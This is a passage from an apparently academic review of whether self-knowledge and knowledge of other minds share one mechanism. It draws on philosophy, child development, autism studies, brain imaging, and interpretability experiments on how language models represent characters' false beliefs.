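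Carruthers replies that these feelings are about the world, not about the mind. A climber's fear is about the ledge, and a rat's uncertainty could similarly be about whether waiting at this port will pay off. A child who asks an adult for help must wonder where the toy is, but she need not think about her own ignorance. Proust partly agrees. She says that people experience such feelings as "this is difficult" rather than as facts about themselves, and she traces part of the dispute to how researchers define metacognition. This report defines it as monitoring one's own knowledge and performance, so the rats have it if their signal tracks whether they chose correctly. That doesn't refute Carruthers, who can accept that the signal exists and still hold that turning it into the judgement "I don't know" takes mindreading.

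### Do I know the capital of Burkina Faso?

Suppose a quizmaster puts this question to Tom, who teaches geography. The capital is Ouagadougou.

If Tom has a monitoring mechanism, he searches his memory and finds the belief that the capital is Ouagadougou. The mechanism copies it into "I believe that the capital is Ouagadougou", and he says yes. This gives him only a belief about what he believes, so he also has to trust his memory enough to call it knowledge. If the search finds nothing, the mechanism has nothing to copy, so the theory needs another step to explain how he gets from an empty search to "I don't know".

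If Tom relies on transparency, he asks himself what the capital is, thinks "Ouagadougou", and concludes that he knows it. Byrne points out that the inference from "*p*" to "I know that *p*" is less secure than the inference from "*p*" to "I believe that *p*". If Tom misremembers the capital as Bobo-Dioulasso, another city in the country, he will be right about what he believes but wrong to conclude that he knows the capital.

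Simulation theory adds little about how Tom judges his own knowledge, since in Goldman's version he introspects and in Gordon's he uses the ascent routine. It adds more when the quizmaster asks whether Tom's neighbour knows the capital. Tom starts from his own answer and adjusts it, so he'll tend to overestimate his neighbour's chances if he knows the capital and underestimate them if he has forgotten it.

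On the one-faculty view, Tom notices "Ouagadougou" coming to mind, remembers that he teaches geography, and judges that a person in this situation probably knows the answer. He uses the same method to judge whether his neighbour knows it, but has less evidence.

All these accounts predict that Tom will wrongly claim to know if Bobo-Dioulasso springs readily to mind. Confident mistakes of this kind, which are the familiar ones in language models, therefore don't help to choose between them. Other cases are more useful:

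- **False evidence.** Someone tells Tom, untruthfully, that he got this question right last week. If he interprets evidence about himself, this should make him more confident that he knows, just as a similar remark about his neighbour would. If he goes by what he can recall, it should make little difference.
- **An unexpected gap.** Tom knows almost every capital but has forgotten this one. His job suggests that he knows it and his memory suggests that he doesn't. Carruthers can count the fact that no name comes to mind as evidence, so the best test is a snap judgement, before a name would have had time to appear. Proust's account allows such a judgement to be better than a guess from Tom's job. Transparency doesn't, because Tom needs the answer before he can conclude that he knows it.
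- **A newly learned fact.** Tom forgets the capital, then looks it up. If he simulates his neighbour, his estimate of the neighbour's chances should rise, although he has learned nothing about the neighbour.

### Predictions for language models

A language model's separate route to self-knowledge would start from a signal that recall produces. When the model processes the name "Burkina Faso", its activations may differ depending on whether it recognises the name, and researchers have found features that respond to such recognition. Someone who sees only the text lacks this signal. For the route to be separate, the signal must also affect what the model says about its own knowledge without passing through the components it uses to work out what others know.

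Nichols and Stich's mechanism needs some adjustment for language models, because a network has no box of separately stored beliefs to copy from. Its stored knowledge is spread across the numbers it learned in training, and a fact shows up in its activations only when the model recalls it. A monitor would therefore have to read the result of recall, or some sign of how recall went. If such a monitor exists, disabling it should leave the model able to name Ouagadougou as the capital of Burkina Faso but unable to tell which capitals it knows. Transparency predicts no such special component. On that view, if researchers patched the model's activations so that it recalled Bobo-Dioulasso instead, it should claim to know the capital just as readily. A model that relied on transparency alone would also struggle to notice when it had made something up, because any date it came up with would count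 as something it believed.

Every version of this view in which the signal tracks successful recall predicts that a model can judge what it knows better than an outsider can. The cleanest test is to compare their judgments before the model answers. Take 100 geography questions that look equally hard, of which the model can answer 50. An outsider who sees only the questions should score an AUC of about 0.5 at picking out those 50, however much geography they know, and the model should do better. A second model with similar training could have part of the same advantage, because it would probably fail on similar questions and could use its own recall to predict the first model's. A fair comparison would therefore include some outsiders trained on different text.

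The accounts also differ on whether damaging one ability would impair the other. The table's entries on damage depend on researchers being able to disable one ability, for example by switching off attention heads, and then test the other.

| Account | Judging others fails: does self-knowledge survive? | Self-knowledge fails: does judging others survive? |
|---|---|---|
| One faculty | No | No |
| Monitoring mechanism | Yes, except for reasoning about one's own states | Yes |
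| Transparency | Yes, if the concept of belief survives | Yes, unless recall itself has failed |
| Simulation (Goldman) | Yes, if the fault lies in taking the other's position | No |
| Simulation (Gordon) | Yes, if the fault lies in taking the other's position | Yes, if the model can still recall facts |

Transparency covers only self-knowledge, so its row relies on the assumption that the model judges others by some other means. On Proust's account, a model that had lost both abilities might still decline questions it was likely to get wrong.

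Damage that impaired only one of the two abilities would be weak evidence of separate machinery, because the harder task usually suffers first. Researchers would need to find cases of each ability being impaired while the other is spared, which psychologists call a *double dissociation*. Nichols and Stich thought that autism and some symptoms of schizophrenia together formed one in people. In a model, a double dissociation would count against the one-faculty view and Goldman's version of simulation, but it wouldn't decide between a monitoring mechanism and transparency.

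Simulation instead predicts that the dependence runs one way. A model would estimate what others know from what it knows itself, so changing its own knowledge should change those estimates. Making it worse at allowing for other people's circumstances should not affect its judgements about itself. Ordinary facts are a poor test because a model probably recalls most easily the facts that people write about most, and more people tend to know those facts. Its ease of recall is therefore a reasonable clue to what others know. Researchers could instead teach it an invented fact, such as the name of a fictional village's founder, and ask before and after training how many people would know it. If the estimate rose, even though the model had no reason to think anyone else had learned the name, the model would be projecting its own knowledge.

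The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that pretending to be a suspension bridge tells you how it will behave in the wind only if you already know some physics, and that pretending to be another person likewise requires a theory of how people think. Goldman and Jane Heal, another simulation theorist, replied that people are similar enough to simulate one another without a theory. This reply is much weaker when a language model simulates its users, because the model has read far more than any of them. If it started from its own knowledge and corrected too little, it would regularly overestimate what they know.

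## What children, autism and brain imaging show

If one faculty handles all minds, children should start to understand their own beliefs and other people's at about the same age. If self-knowledge relies on a separate process, it could develop earlier. Psychologists have tested this in children. They have also studied autism, the effects of distraction, and brain imaging to look for cases where one ability is impaired or active without the other. The results depend a good deal on which kind of self-knowledge they measured.

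### Children's own false beliefs

In 1988, Gopnik and the psychologist Janet Astington published experiments in which they asked three- to five-year-olds about their own mistakes. In the best-known task of this kind, a child sees a sweet box and says there are sweets in it. The experimenter opens the box to show that it holds pencils, closes it, and asks what the child first thought was inside. Many three-year-olds answer "pencils", although they said "sweets" a minute earlier. Many also say that another child who has never looked inside will think it holds pencils. Children who get one question right tend to get the other right.

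Henry Wellman, David Cross and Julanne Watson pooled 178 studies of false-belief understanding in 2001. They found that children improved with age in practically the same way on questions about themselves and questions about others. Symeonidou, Doherty and Ross (2025), in *Thinking about thinking*, tested 52 Scottish children three times over a year, starting when they were three or four. The children answered equal numbers of questions about their own mental states and those of someone else, usually a puppet. Average scores on the two sets did not differ significantly at any visit, and children's scores on one set correlated with their scores on the other at 0.68 at the first visit and 0.62 at the last. Neither set consistently came first, as 19% of the children passed the questions about themselves first, 27% passed the questions about others first, and 33% passed both at the same visit.

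This is good evidence of parity, but only for questions about past beliefs. Introspection is supposed to reveal what someone believes now, so a defender of the monitoring mechanism can say that the child knew what they believed while they believed it. The defender still has to explain why the child can't just remember having said "sweets". A likely answer is that three-year-olds don't yet understand that anyone's belief can be false, including their own, so the memory makes no sense to them.

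### Children who think they know

Young children find it especially hard to recognise their own ignorance when they have partial information. In 2012, Rohwer, Kloo and Perner reported an experiment with 92 children aged three to seven. Some children saw which toy went into a box, and some had no idea what it could be. Others saw two toys and knew that one of them had gone into the box, but not which. In the first two cases, even three-year-olds could correctly say whether they knew what was in the box. In the third, which the researchers called partial exposure, only children over five could. A second experiment, with 101 children and more toys, gave similar results for the under-fives.

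A child who followed the rule that people know what they have seen would have said "no" in the third case too. The younger children seem to have judged by whether a possible answer came to mind, much as a language model might when it gives a date for an unfamiliar treaty. Transparency and Carruthers's view can both explain this, as they can Tom's claim to know a capital that he has misremembered. The result is harder to explain if a monitor reliably detects whether the child has a belief about the box, unless guessing is enough to create that belief.

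To test parity, researchers would also have to ask about another child who saw the same two toys. If children said that they knew which toy was in the box but the other child didn't, they would be using different methods for the two judgements.

### Whether self-monitoring develops first

Symeonidou and colleagues also gave their 52 children a confidence task. The children looked at two heavily pixelated drawings and pointed to the one that showed, for example, a duck. They then pointed to a picture of a child who looked either sure or unsure, to show how confident they were. At the first visit, when the average age was just under four, 80% of the children passed this task, 52% passed tests of inhibitory control, and 19% passed the theory-of-mind questions. Inhibitory control is the ability to suppress an obvious response, for example by saying "night" to a picture of the sun.

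Children's confidence scores at the first visit correlated at 0.38 with their answers about other people's minds a year later. In a statistical model of all three visits, metacognition predicted theory of mind only through inhibitory control. Symeonidou and colleagues think this supports a version of simulation theory in which children first learn to notice their own mental states, then learn to think about other people's once they can set their own aside.

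The pass mark for the confidence task is too low to support that conclusion. The score was the share of "sure" answers that were right minus the share that were wrong, and any score above zero was a pass. At the first visit, children picked the right drawing on an average of 6.7 trials out of 10. A child with that accuracy who said "sure" every time would score 0.34 and pass, despite showing no ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. The scores were also noisy, with a correlation of only 0.08 between children's first scores and their scores six months later.

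Other long-term studies that the paper reviews had mixed results. In several, theory of mind at age four predicted how well children later understood what helps people remember things. In another, how well six-year-olds judged their certainty about a memory predicted their theory of mind at seven. Which ability comes first may depend on the kind of metacognition, since a child can feel unsure without knowing anything about how memory works. It may also depend on culture. An earlier study by the same group found that metacognition and inhibitory control predicted theory of mind in Scottish children but not in Japanese children.

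### Confidence judgements in autism

On average, autistic people find many mindreading tasks harder than other people do. On the one-faculty view, they should also judge their own performance less accurately. Goldman predicted that they would not, as did Nichols and Stich.

Nicholson, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading*, tested this with 25 autistic and 25 non-autistic children and teenagers of similar age and IQ. Carruthers was one of the authors. On each of 60 trials, participants chose the lighter or more densely dotted of two patches and then answered the question "Are you confident?" The main measure was the *M-ratio*, a standard way of dividing the sensitivity people show by what their task performance would allow:

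$$\text{M-ratio} = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

Here *d*′ measures how well a person can tell the patches apart. Meta-*d*′ is the *d*′ at which an ideal observer's confidence would separate right answers from wrong ones as well as this person's does. A meta-*d*′/*d*′ ratio of 1 means that the person's confidence reflects all the information behind their choices, and 0 means that it is unrelated to whether they are right.

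The two groups were equally good at telling the patches apart, but the average M-ratio was 0.51 in the autistic group and 1.45 in the other. The averages differed by 0.67 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), between the values psychologists usually call moderate (0.5) and large (0.8).

In a second version, participants bet on their choices without having to say whether they were confident. After each choice, they picked a triangle to bet 30 points that they had been right, or a circle to bet 10. Autistic participants did about as well as the others. Nicholson and colleagues suggest that a hard choice feels unpleasant and makes a risky bet look unattractive, so people can bet sensibly without thinking about their own minds. Proust would expect the same result, though she would call the ability metacognition.

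One weakness is that both versions used the same payoffs, which gave people little reason to express doubt. Anyone who was more likely to be right than wrong would earn most by always picking the triangle or answering "yes". If one group worked this out more often than the other, its confidence answers would look less accurate for a reason unrelated to self-knowledge.

Several other studies have found lower accuracy in autistic people. *Metacognitive monitoring and the hypercorrection effect in autism and the general population* (Williams, Bergström and Grainger, 2018) found it in 11 autistic children compared with 11 others. *Relationships between implicit and explicit uncertainty monitoring and mindreading* (Nicholson, Williams and colleagues, 2019) found it in autistic adults, although they were as good as other adults at opting out of hard trials. *Computations of confidence are modulated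 by mentalizing ability* (Van der Plas, Livingston and colleagues, 2021) found it in 40 autistic participants.

But the result has not held up consistently. In *Putting Your Money Where Your Mouth is* (Carpenter, Williams and Nicholson, 2019), people bet on their decisions, and autistic adults were as accurate as matched adults, though slower. In *Metacognition and Cognitive Flexibility in Autistic and Neurotypically‐Developing Populations* (2025), autistic participants were worse at mentally rotating shapes but had higher metacognitive efficiency on that task. A meta-analysis by Carpenter and Williams (2023) found a modest reduction in autistic children and almost no difference in adults. Some of the disagreement may come from the measures, since confidence reports also reflect how well people do the task and how readily they say they are sure (Fazioli, 2026).

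The one-faculty view does not easily explain the results in adults. Its defenders would have to show that the adults' mindreading had also improved, or that the adults had found another way to judge their own performance. Carpenter and colleagues' participants took extra time, which hints that they had found another way.

Van der Plas and colleagues also found a positive correlation between mindreading and metacognition in 477 people from the general population. Nicholson and colleagues put the correlation at about 0.25 across several studies, so one ability accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. In Nicholson and colleagues' own experiments, the accuracy of people's confidence judgments correlated at 0.24 and 0.26 with how well they described animated triangles in terms of beliefs and intentions, but not significantly with how well they read mental states from photographs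 of eyes. However, the samples were too small to detect a correlation of about 0.25 reliably.

*Dissociation between implicit and explicit gaze perception and their metacognitive representations* (2026) reports a somewhat stronger link (−0.34) between autistic traits and metacognitive sensitivity when people explicitly judged gaze. But this sensitivity, measured by AUC, averaged 0.44 for people with more autistic traits and 0.54 for people with fewer. Chance is 0.5, so neither group showed much sensitivity for autistic traits to reduce.

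### Mindreading and confidence at the same time

Autism could affect two separate systems. To rule this out, Nicholson and colleagues tried to interfere with mindreading in non-autistic adults. If confidence judgements use the same mental resources as mindreading, they should get worse when people do both at once.

Forty students did the confidence task on its own. Another 40 did it while listening to actors speak short phrases and choosing which of two words, such as "uneasy" and "provoked", described the speaker's state of mind. The M-ratio was lower in the second group (*d* = 0.47). Another 80 students did the gambling version, where the extra task made no significant difference.

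Any second task might be distracting, so the researchers later recruited two more groups. One heard the same phrases but judged whether the speaker was male or female. The other also judged the speaker's sex, but heard sentences that actors had read in a neutral voice with the words in reverse order, which left almost no mental state to detect.

| Second task | People analysed | Average *d*′ | Average meta-*d*′ | Average M-ratio |
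|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 1.31 | 1.76 | 1.52 |
| Speaker's state of mind | 39 | 1.27 | 1.13 | 0.02 |
| Speaker's gender, normal phrases | 30 | 1.23 | 1.14 | 1.02 |
| Speaker's gender, reversed word order | 31 | 1.16 | 1.43 | 1.73 |

Measured by M-ratio, only the mindreading task significantly impaired metacognition, as the one-faculty view predicts. But meta-*d*′ and *d*′ were both almost the same whether people judged the speaker's state of mind or the speaker's gender. The difference in M-ratio between these two groups therefore probably comes from a few extreme values, positive or negative, produced by dividing meta-*d*′ by a *d*′ close to zero. The ratios in the mindreading group had a standard deviation of 3.98.

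Nicholson and colleagues had suspected that people might pick up the speaker's feelings from the normal phrases automatically, which could explain why the two groups had the same meta-*d*′. The best remaining evidence is then the contrast with the reversed sentences (*d* = 0.62). But the researchers acknowledge that choosing between a new pair of emotion words each time may simply take more attention than choosing between "male" and "female".

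Even a clear result would not rule out Goldman's version of simulation theory, in which reading another mind involves introspection and so would also compete with confidence judgements. The experiment is mainly evidence against the view that there are two separate systems.

### Overlap in the brain

Brain-imaging researchers usually call mindreading *mentalizing*. In *Thinking about thinking*, Vaccaro and Fleming (2018) combined 47 imaging studies of metacognition, with 2,215 participants. They mapped the brain areas where the studies reported activity more often than chance would predict, then compared this map with one from a text-mining database for the word "mentalising".

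The maps overlapped in two areas near the midline at the front of the brain, the ventromedial and the anterior dorsomedial prefrontal cortex. The insula and the sides of the prefrontal cortex appeared only on the metacognition map, and the temporoparietal junction, towards the back of each side of the brain, appeared only on the mentalizing map. Both maps included the precuneus, further back on the midline, but mostly different parts of it. The method finds locations and does not give an effect size for the overlap.

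Overlap of this kind doesn't show that the two tasks share a computation. A scanner measures changes in blood oxygen in cubes of tissue, often about three millimetres across, each containing a very large number of neurons. Separate groups of neurons in the same cube could handle the two tasks. Combining studies makes locations even less precise, because the method treats each reported location as a patch and people's brains differ. A region could also do something that both tasks need, such as keeping track of difficulty. Vaccaro and Fleming say that some of the activity they link to confidence may reflect difficulty or response time instead.

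Most of Vaccaro and Fleming's data also concern how confident people felt. Only 11 of the studies reported how well confidence tracked accuracy, and the analysis of these found no consistent location in the brain. The separate areas are equally hard to interpret, because mentalizing studies often ask about emotions and social intentions, while metacognition studies ask about memories and visual decisions. This difference in subject matter could explain why different areas respond. Vaccaro and Fleming call for studies in which the same people judge themselves and others on matched tasks.

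### Betting on oneself and on others

*Neurocomputational mechanisms of confidence in self and others* (Bang, Moran and colleagues, 2022) describes a study much closer to this. In a scanner, 21 people watched moving dots, some of which drifted together to the left or right. They either judged the direction themselves or waited while another player supposedly did so, without learning the player's answer. They then chose between a small certain reward and a larger gamble on the judgement being right. The three other players were right 55%, 75% and 95% of the time, which participants had to learn from the results.

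Participants gambled on 72% of their own judgements and 61% of other players'. The difficulty of the dots affected both kinds of bet equally, but the other player's ability affected only bets on that player. The model that fitted the bets best calculates confidence in another player by combining the two:

$$C_{\text{other}} = \sum_s P(s \mid \text{evidence}) \times P(\text{other is right} \mid s)$$

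Here *s* stands for each possible pattern of movement. Suppose a participant thinks there is a 70% chance that the dots were hard to read and a 30% chance that they were easy. If they expect the player to be right 60% of the time on hard dots and 95% on easy ones, their confidence in the player should be 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.95, or about 0.71. For their own judgements, participants needed only the probability that the direction they had chosen was right.

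Activity in the temporoparietal junction tracked confidence in other players' judgements but not in the participant's own. The dorsomedial prefrontal cortex became less active as confidence in others rose. It tended to become more active as confidence in oneself rose, but that result was not statistically significant. If this reversal is real, it shows how overlap can mislead. Vaccaro and Fleming's method ignored whether activity rose or fell with confidence, so a region that responded in opposite ways to self and other would still have appeared on both maps.

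Bang and colleagues conclude that their results count against both simulation and the idea that people apply mindreading to themselves. But the behavioural evidence against simulation is weak. The projection model they tested assumed that people attribute their own confidence to others without adjusting it. They acknowledge that people might start from their own confidence and adjust it for the player's record, which is what most simulation theorists would expect. The predictions of such a model differ only subtly from those of the best-performing model.

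The evidence against the one-faculty view is stronger, because a region associated with mindreading did not track people's confidence in themselves. But the difference between self and other in that region was barely significant (*p* = 0.049) in a sample of 21. The region may also have been responding to the task of estimating a stranger's ability, which only the judgements about others required. Carruthers accepts that the faculty receives different information about oneself and about others.

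### Disrupting one ability

Imaging shows which brain activity accompanies a task, but not whether the task depends on that activity. In *Frontopolar Cortex Interacts With Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex to Causally Guide Metacognition*, Kapetaniou, Moisa and colleagues (2025) tested this by passing a weak alternating current through the scalp over the very front of the brain in 39 adults. The participants chose between a smaller sum of money now and 10 Swiss francs later, then rated how confident they were that they had chosen best. They also did a false-belief task, in which Jack may move a ball from one hat to another while Jill is away.

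A current alternating five times a second weakened the link between people's confidence and the strength of their preferences by about a quarter (*p* = 0.04), but had no significant effect on the false-belief task. If the two abilities depended on one faculty in that region, the current should have impaired both. However, the researchers had expected the current to improve metacognition, and its effect did not differ significantly from that of a control current at another frequency. They also chose two very different tasks to avoid finding a correlation that came only from similar demands. This makes it harder to tell whether performance on the false-belief task held up because the two abilities are separate or because that task was less sensitive to disruption.

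Kapetaniou and colleagues also report that people with better metacognition tended to have lower mentalizing scores (*r* = −0.39), which they count against the one-faculty view. But the score was the extra time people took to answer when Jill's belief was false, minus any such delay when they answered from their own point of view. A higher score may therefore mean that someone found mindreading harder. If so, people with better metacognition also tended to be better mindreaders, as the one-faculty view predicts.

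### Belief, confidence and ignorance

The human evidence for parity is strongest for attributing beliefs. Children seem to need the same understanding of false belief to say what they used to think and what someone else thinks. For confidence, the evidence is mixed. Vaccaro and Fleming tentatively suggest a compromise in which people have lower-level feelings of uncertainty about their own performance and use some of the machinery of mindreading to turn them into explicit judgements. This would explain why autistic children bet as well as others but were less accurate when asked if they were confident. However, that contrast comes from one sample of 50, and the deficit seems largely absent in adults. For ignorance, the partial-exposure experiments show that young children can be badly wrong about what they know, but without a matched question about another child, the experiments cannot show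 whether children make this error only about themselves.

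## How language models track others' beliefs, and whether the mechanism is special to minds

Most of the theories described so far assume that people have some means of understanding minds in particular, and disagree about whether it also produces self-knowledge. A language model may have no such means. To predict where Sally will look, it has to track an old state of the world separately from the present one, as it would for an outdated map or file copy. On the *domain-general* view, a model uses the same machinery for all of these, and none of it is dedicated to minds.

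The psychologist Deborah Zaitchik published a test of this in 1990, the *false-photograph task*. Someone photographs an object, the object moves, and the child has to say where it is in the photograph. As in Sally's story, the right answer is the old location, but nobody in the task has a false belief. Preschool children find this hard too, which suggests that some of their trouble with Sally's story has little to do with minds. The comparison isn't perfect, because an old photograph correctly shows how things were when it was taken, whereas Sally is wrong about how things are now.

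In adults, the same comparison has mostly provided evidence against the domain-general view. Sahin and colleagues recount that the right temporoparietal junction responds considerably more to stories about false beliefs than to matched stories about outdated photographs, maps or signs. Researchers usually take this as evidence that people have machinery dedicated to reasoning about minds, though some suspect that the belief stories just make different demands on memory. In a language model, researchers can go further by checking whether the same components produce the answers about Sally and the photograph.

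### Reading a character's belief from the activations

Early work looked only at beliefs. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used stories such as one about Noor, a barista who fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker swaps it for almond milk, and Noor either sees this or doesn't. The researchers followed each story with a statement, such as "the pitcher contains almond milk", and labelled it true or false from the main character's point of view and from that of an all-knowing observer. They trained probes on every attention head of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to predict the two labels.

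Probes could read the observer's label from many attention heads. For Noor's label, probes on most heads did no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were over 80% accurate. Some heads carried both labels, so a probe could detect whether Noor and the observer agreed.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether these signals affected the model's answers by steering the most informative heads while it answered questions about characters' beliefs. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the character saw the change and when they missed it, and the percentage of scenarios in which the model got both versions right.

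| Model and steering | Character saw the change | Character missed it | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, none | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral, random direction | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| Mistral, towards "true for the character" | 96 | 30 | 29 |
| Mistral, away from "true for the observer" | 84 | 49 | 41 |
| Mistral, towards "true for the character, false for the observer" | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek, none | 73 | 47 | 37 |
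| DeepSeek, towards "true for the character, false for the observer" | 63 | 74 | 38 |

Steering changed the model's answers only when it weakened the observer's view as well as strengthening the character's belief. This suggests that the unsteered model had mostly been answering from what was really in the pitcher. Steering along the direction that contrasts the two views doubled Mistral's accuracy on false beliefs. DeepSeek's accuracy on false beliefs rose similarly, but its accuracy on true beliefs fell, and the share of scenarios in which it got both answers right hardly changed. Part of the effect may be a general push towards the out-of-date answer rather than better tracking of what the character saw.

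The observer's label, which Zhu and colleagues describe as the model's own belief, is the reader's view of the story. It doesn't involve stored knowledge, since the model couldn't have learned in training what is in a fictional pitcher. It doesn't measure confidence either. Every statement was true or false in the story, so the probes never had to identify a case where the pitcher's contents were left open, and they could not have found a signal for "I don't know". The same limits apply to *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which extends the method to models that process video. Its characters move around a grid of rooms where a closed door blocks the view, and the probes again contrast a character's view with that of an all-knowing viewer.

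### How robust these representations are

In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024) ran similar probes on 12 Pythia and Llama-2 models. The probes could generally decode the reader's view from the first layers, but the character's belief only from the middle ones. Both were easier to decode in larger models. Probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance, so the original results weren't due to probes flexible enough to fit any labels.

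That control doesn't rule out simple cues in the stories. The model has had little chance to process the plot in its first layers, so the early signal might be something as basic as whether the statement names the last kind of milk mentioned in the story. In Noor's story, this cue would give the observer's answer every time.

Bortoletto and colleagues also changed the prompts in four ways. They added ten random tokens, added a belief statement from another story, specified that the statement was about the end of the story, or spelled out the character's initial belief. They expected the last two changes to help. But even changes that preserved the meaning could make the character's belief harder to read. The model may still have encoded the belief in those cases, but in a way that a simple probe can't read. Still, a direction found with one wording may not mean the same thing with another,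 which matters when comparing directions for self and other across differently worded tasks.

The reader's view also seems to come first in training. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, tested Olmo2 and Pythia models at different points in training. The models generally learned to report facts about a scene, such as where the shovel ended up, before they could predict where a misinformed character would look for it. This order fits the domain-general view, but a mechanism dedicated to beliefs would probably also develop later, because it would need those facts too.

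Rivière and colleagues found that, before chat training, the largest Olmo2 model they tested got false beliefs right more often than chance only if the question included a verb like "thinks". The same verb also led it to attribute false beliefs to characters who had watched the object move. When they asked about the character who had moved the object, and so knew where it was, the model's answers depended partly on what the other character knew. One might expect these mistakes if the model detects that someone in the story has an outdated belief but doesn't reliably track who.

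### Following one answer through the network

A probe can find a belief in the activations without showing how the model gets from the story to the answer. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out the steps, mainly in the 80-layer model Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In one of their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The model appears to answer it like this:

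1. It labels people, containers and drinks by the order in which they appear. Carla is person 2, the cup is container 2 and coffee is drink 2. The labels for people and containers are in place by layers 20 to 34.
2. At the word "coffee", it gathers the labels that belong together. In layers 33 to 38, the activations there amount to "person 2, container 2, drink 2".
3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so copies of "person 2" and "container 2" reach the final position. Attention heads match these copies to the ones stored at "coffee" and bring back "drink 2". The final position now has the label of the answer but not the word.
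4. Between layers 52 and 56, attention heads match "drink 2" to the word it labels and bring back "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each of these matches a *lookback*. The model stores a label next to some information, carries a copy of the label forward, and uses the copy to find the information when needed. Because the model processes the story before the question, it would otherwise have to prepare every possible answer in advance.

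The best evidence for this account comes from an experiment where patching produced an answer that was wrong for both stories. The researchers wrote another story with new drinks and the characters in the opposite order, so that Carla came first and her drink was tea. They then copied the activations at the final position from this story into the original. When they copied them after layer 56, the model answered "tea", so the activations already contained the word itself. When they copied them between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", so the activations could not yet have contained the word "tea". They encoded only "drink 1", which is tea in the new story but beer in the original.

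If the story adds that Bob can see what Carla does, the model needs another step to work out that Bob also knows about the coffee. It marks the sentence about who can see whom, and later uses that mark to bring information about Carla into the answer about Bob. Patching the sentence changed the answer up to layer 23, and patching the question changed it after layer 31. Between those layers, the researchers had to patch both to change the answer, as they would if the model were matching two copies of the same mark. They think this information is Carla's label, but they can't confirm this using stories with only two characters.

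Nothing about the four numbered steps is obviously mental. Other researchers had already found order labels in models tracking ordinary objects, and a model would presumably follow much the same steps to say what Carla *put* in the cup. The step that depends on who can see whom is a better candidate for a mechanism specific to minds, but Prakash and colleagues didn't compare it with what the model does on a similar task that involves no minds.

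### Beliefs, photographs and Python lists

Sahin and colleagues made that kind of comparison, using beliefs, photographs and Python code. In one belief story, Alice sees a taco truck on Elm Avenue and drives away, and then Bob moves the truck to Juniper Lane. In the photograph version, a photographer photographs the truck before Bob moves it. The other stories were about dyed hair and a library book. The code version compared a copy of a list with another name for the same list.

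These stories came in pairs, designed to separate "this is out of date" from "the answer is Elm Avenue". Suppose that in story A the truck moves from Elm to Juniper while Alice is away. In story B it moves from Juniper to Elm while she watches. Alice will go to Elm in both, but only in story A is her belief out of date. Now copy one head's output from story A into story B. A head that only carries the answer should change nothing, because the answer is the same. A head that signals an out-of-date belief should push the model towards the old location in story B, which is Juniper. The *mediation score* measures this push:

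$$s = \bigl(z^{*}_{\text{Juniper}} - z^{*}_{\text{Elm}}\bigr) - \bigl(z_{\text{Juniper}} - z_{\text{Elm}}\bigr)$$

Here *z* is an answer's logit in story B before patching, and *z*\* is its logit afterwards. If Elm leads by 6 logits before the patch and by 2 after it, the head scores 4. In other pairs, the answer changed while the belief stayed out of date (or up to date), or the answer and whether the belief was up to date both changed.

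On the belief task, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct used one group of attention heads, mostly in layers 29 to 35, to signal an out-of-date belief and a later group to retrieve the answer. Only five heads belonged to both groups. The effects were also nearly additive. When both things changed, the scores across all the heads correlated at 0.98 with the sum of the scores from each change separately, compared with 0.81 and 0.72 for each set of scores alone. Gemma-2-27B, a model from another company, gave similar results.

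To compare tasks, Sahin and colleagues correlated the heads' scores on one task with their scores on another, counting negative scores as zero.

| Tasks compared | Scores for the out-of-date signal | Scores for retrieving the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Belief and photograph | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Belief and code | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Photograph and code | 0.85 | 0.73 |

A few strong heads largely determine these figures, because most heads have almost no effect on any task. The figures show that the same heads matter across tasks, but not that those heads do the same thing in each one. To test whether they do, Sahin and colleagues steered 22 of the out-of-date heads with directions taken from each task. The next table gives each effect, relative to that of random directions of the same length, as a percentage of the effect of the task's own directions. On belief prompts, 100% is a shift of 20.9 logits.

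| Prompts | Belief directions | Photograph directions | Code directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photograph | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

Reversing the directions reversed their effects, and giving each head a direction meant for another head had almost no effect. On belief prompts, directions from photographs worked slightly better than the belief directions, even though the researchers had derived the belief directions from the same prompts they tested. This is the strongest evidence for the domain-general view, because the photograph directions should have done worse if these heads needed something extra to handle beliefs. The directions transferred poorly to and from code, however, which suggests that the heads also carry something specific to each kind of task.

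As the change in the later heads' attention suggested, the out-of-date signal seems to work partly by directing those heads to the old location. But when Sahin and colleagues removed the signal from false-belief stories, the model's accuracy fell only from 97% to 94%, about as much as with a random direction. Adding the signal to true-belief stories lowered accuracy more, from 93% to 64%, compared with 86% for a random direction. The researchers then left the signal altered but restored the later heads' *queries*, the part of the computation that determines where a head attends. This undid 58% of the shift in logits on true-belief stories but only 21% on false-belief ones, so most of the effect on false-belief stories reaches the answer by some other route.

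The old location always came first in the stories, so a head that seems to signal "out of date" might just be signalling "the first place mentioned". Sahin and colleagues used code to separate the two possibilities. For each direction of patching, they wrote 40 pairs of short programs with the answer at the same position in both programs. Patching the heads still shifted the answer by about as much as before.

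In another set of programs, the heads distinguished a copied list from the original even when the question was about an item that hadn't changed. If this carries over to stories, the signal would be closer to "Alice has missed something" than to "Alice is wrong about the truck". That would fit the errors Rivière and colleagues found, but nobody has tested it on beliefs.

### Paintings, dreams and other contexts

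Experiments on other models also suggest that the mechanism isn't special to belief. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave three small models prompts in which a cup is blue in reality and green in a painting. In other prompts, the second colour belonged to a belief, a dream, a film, the past, a hypothetical situation and so on. The researchers searched for a small set of directions that controlled which of the two colours the model gave, then tested the directions found for one kind of context on the others.

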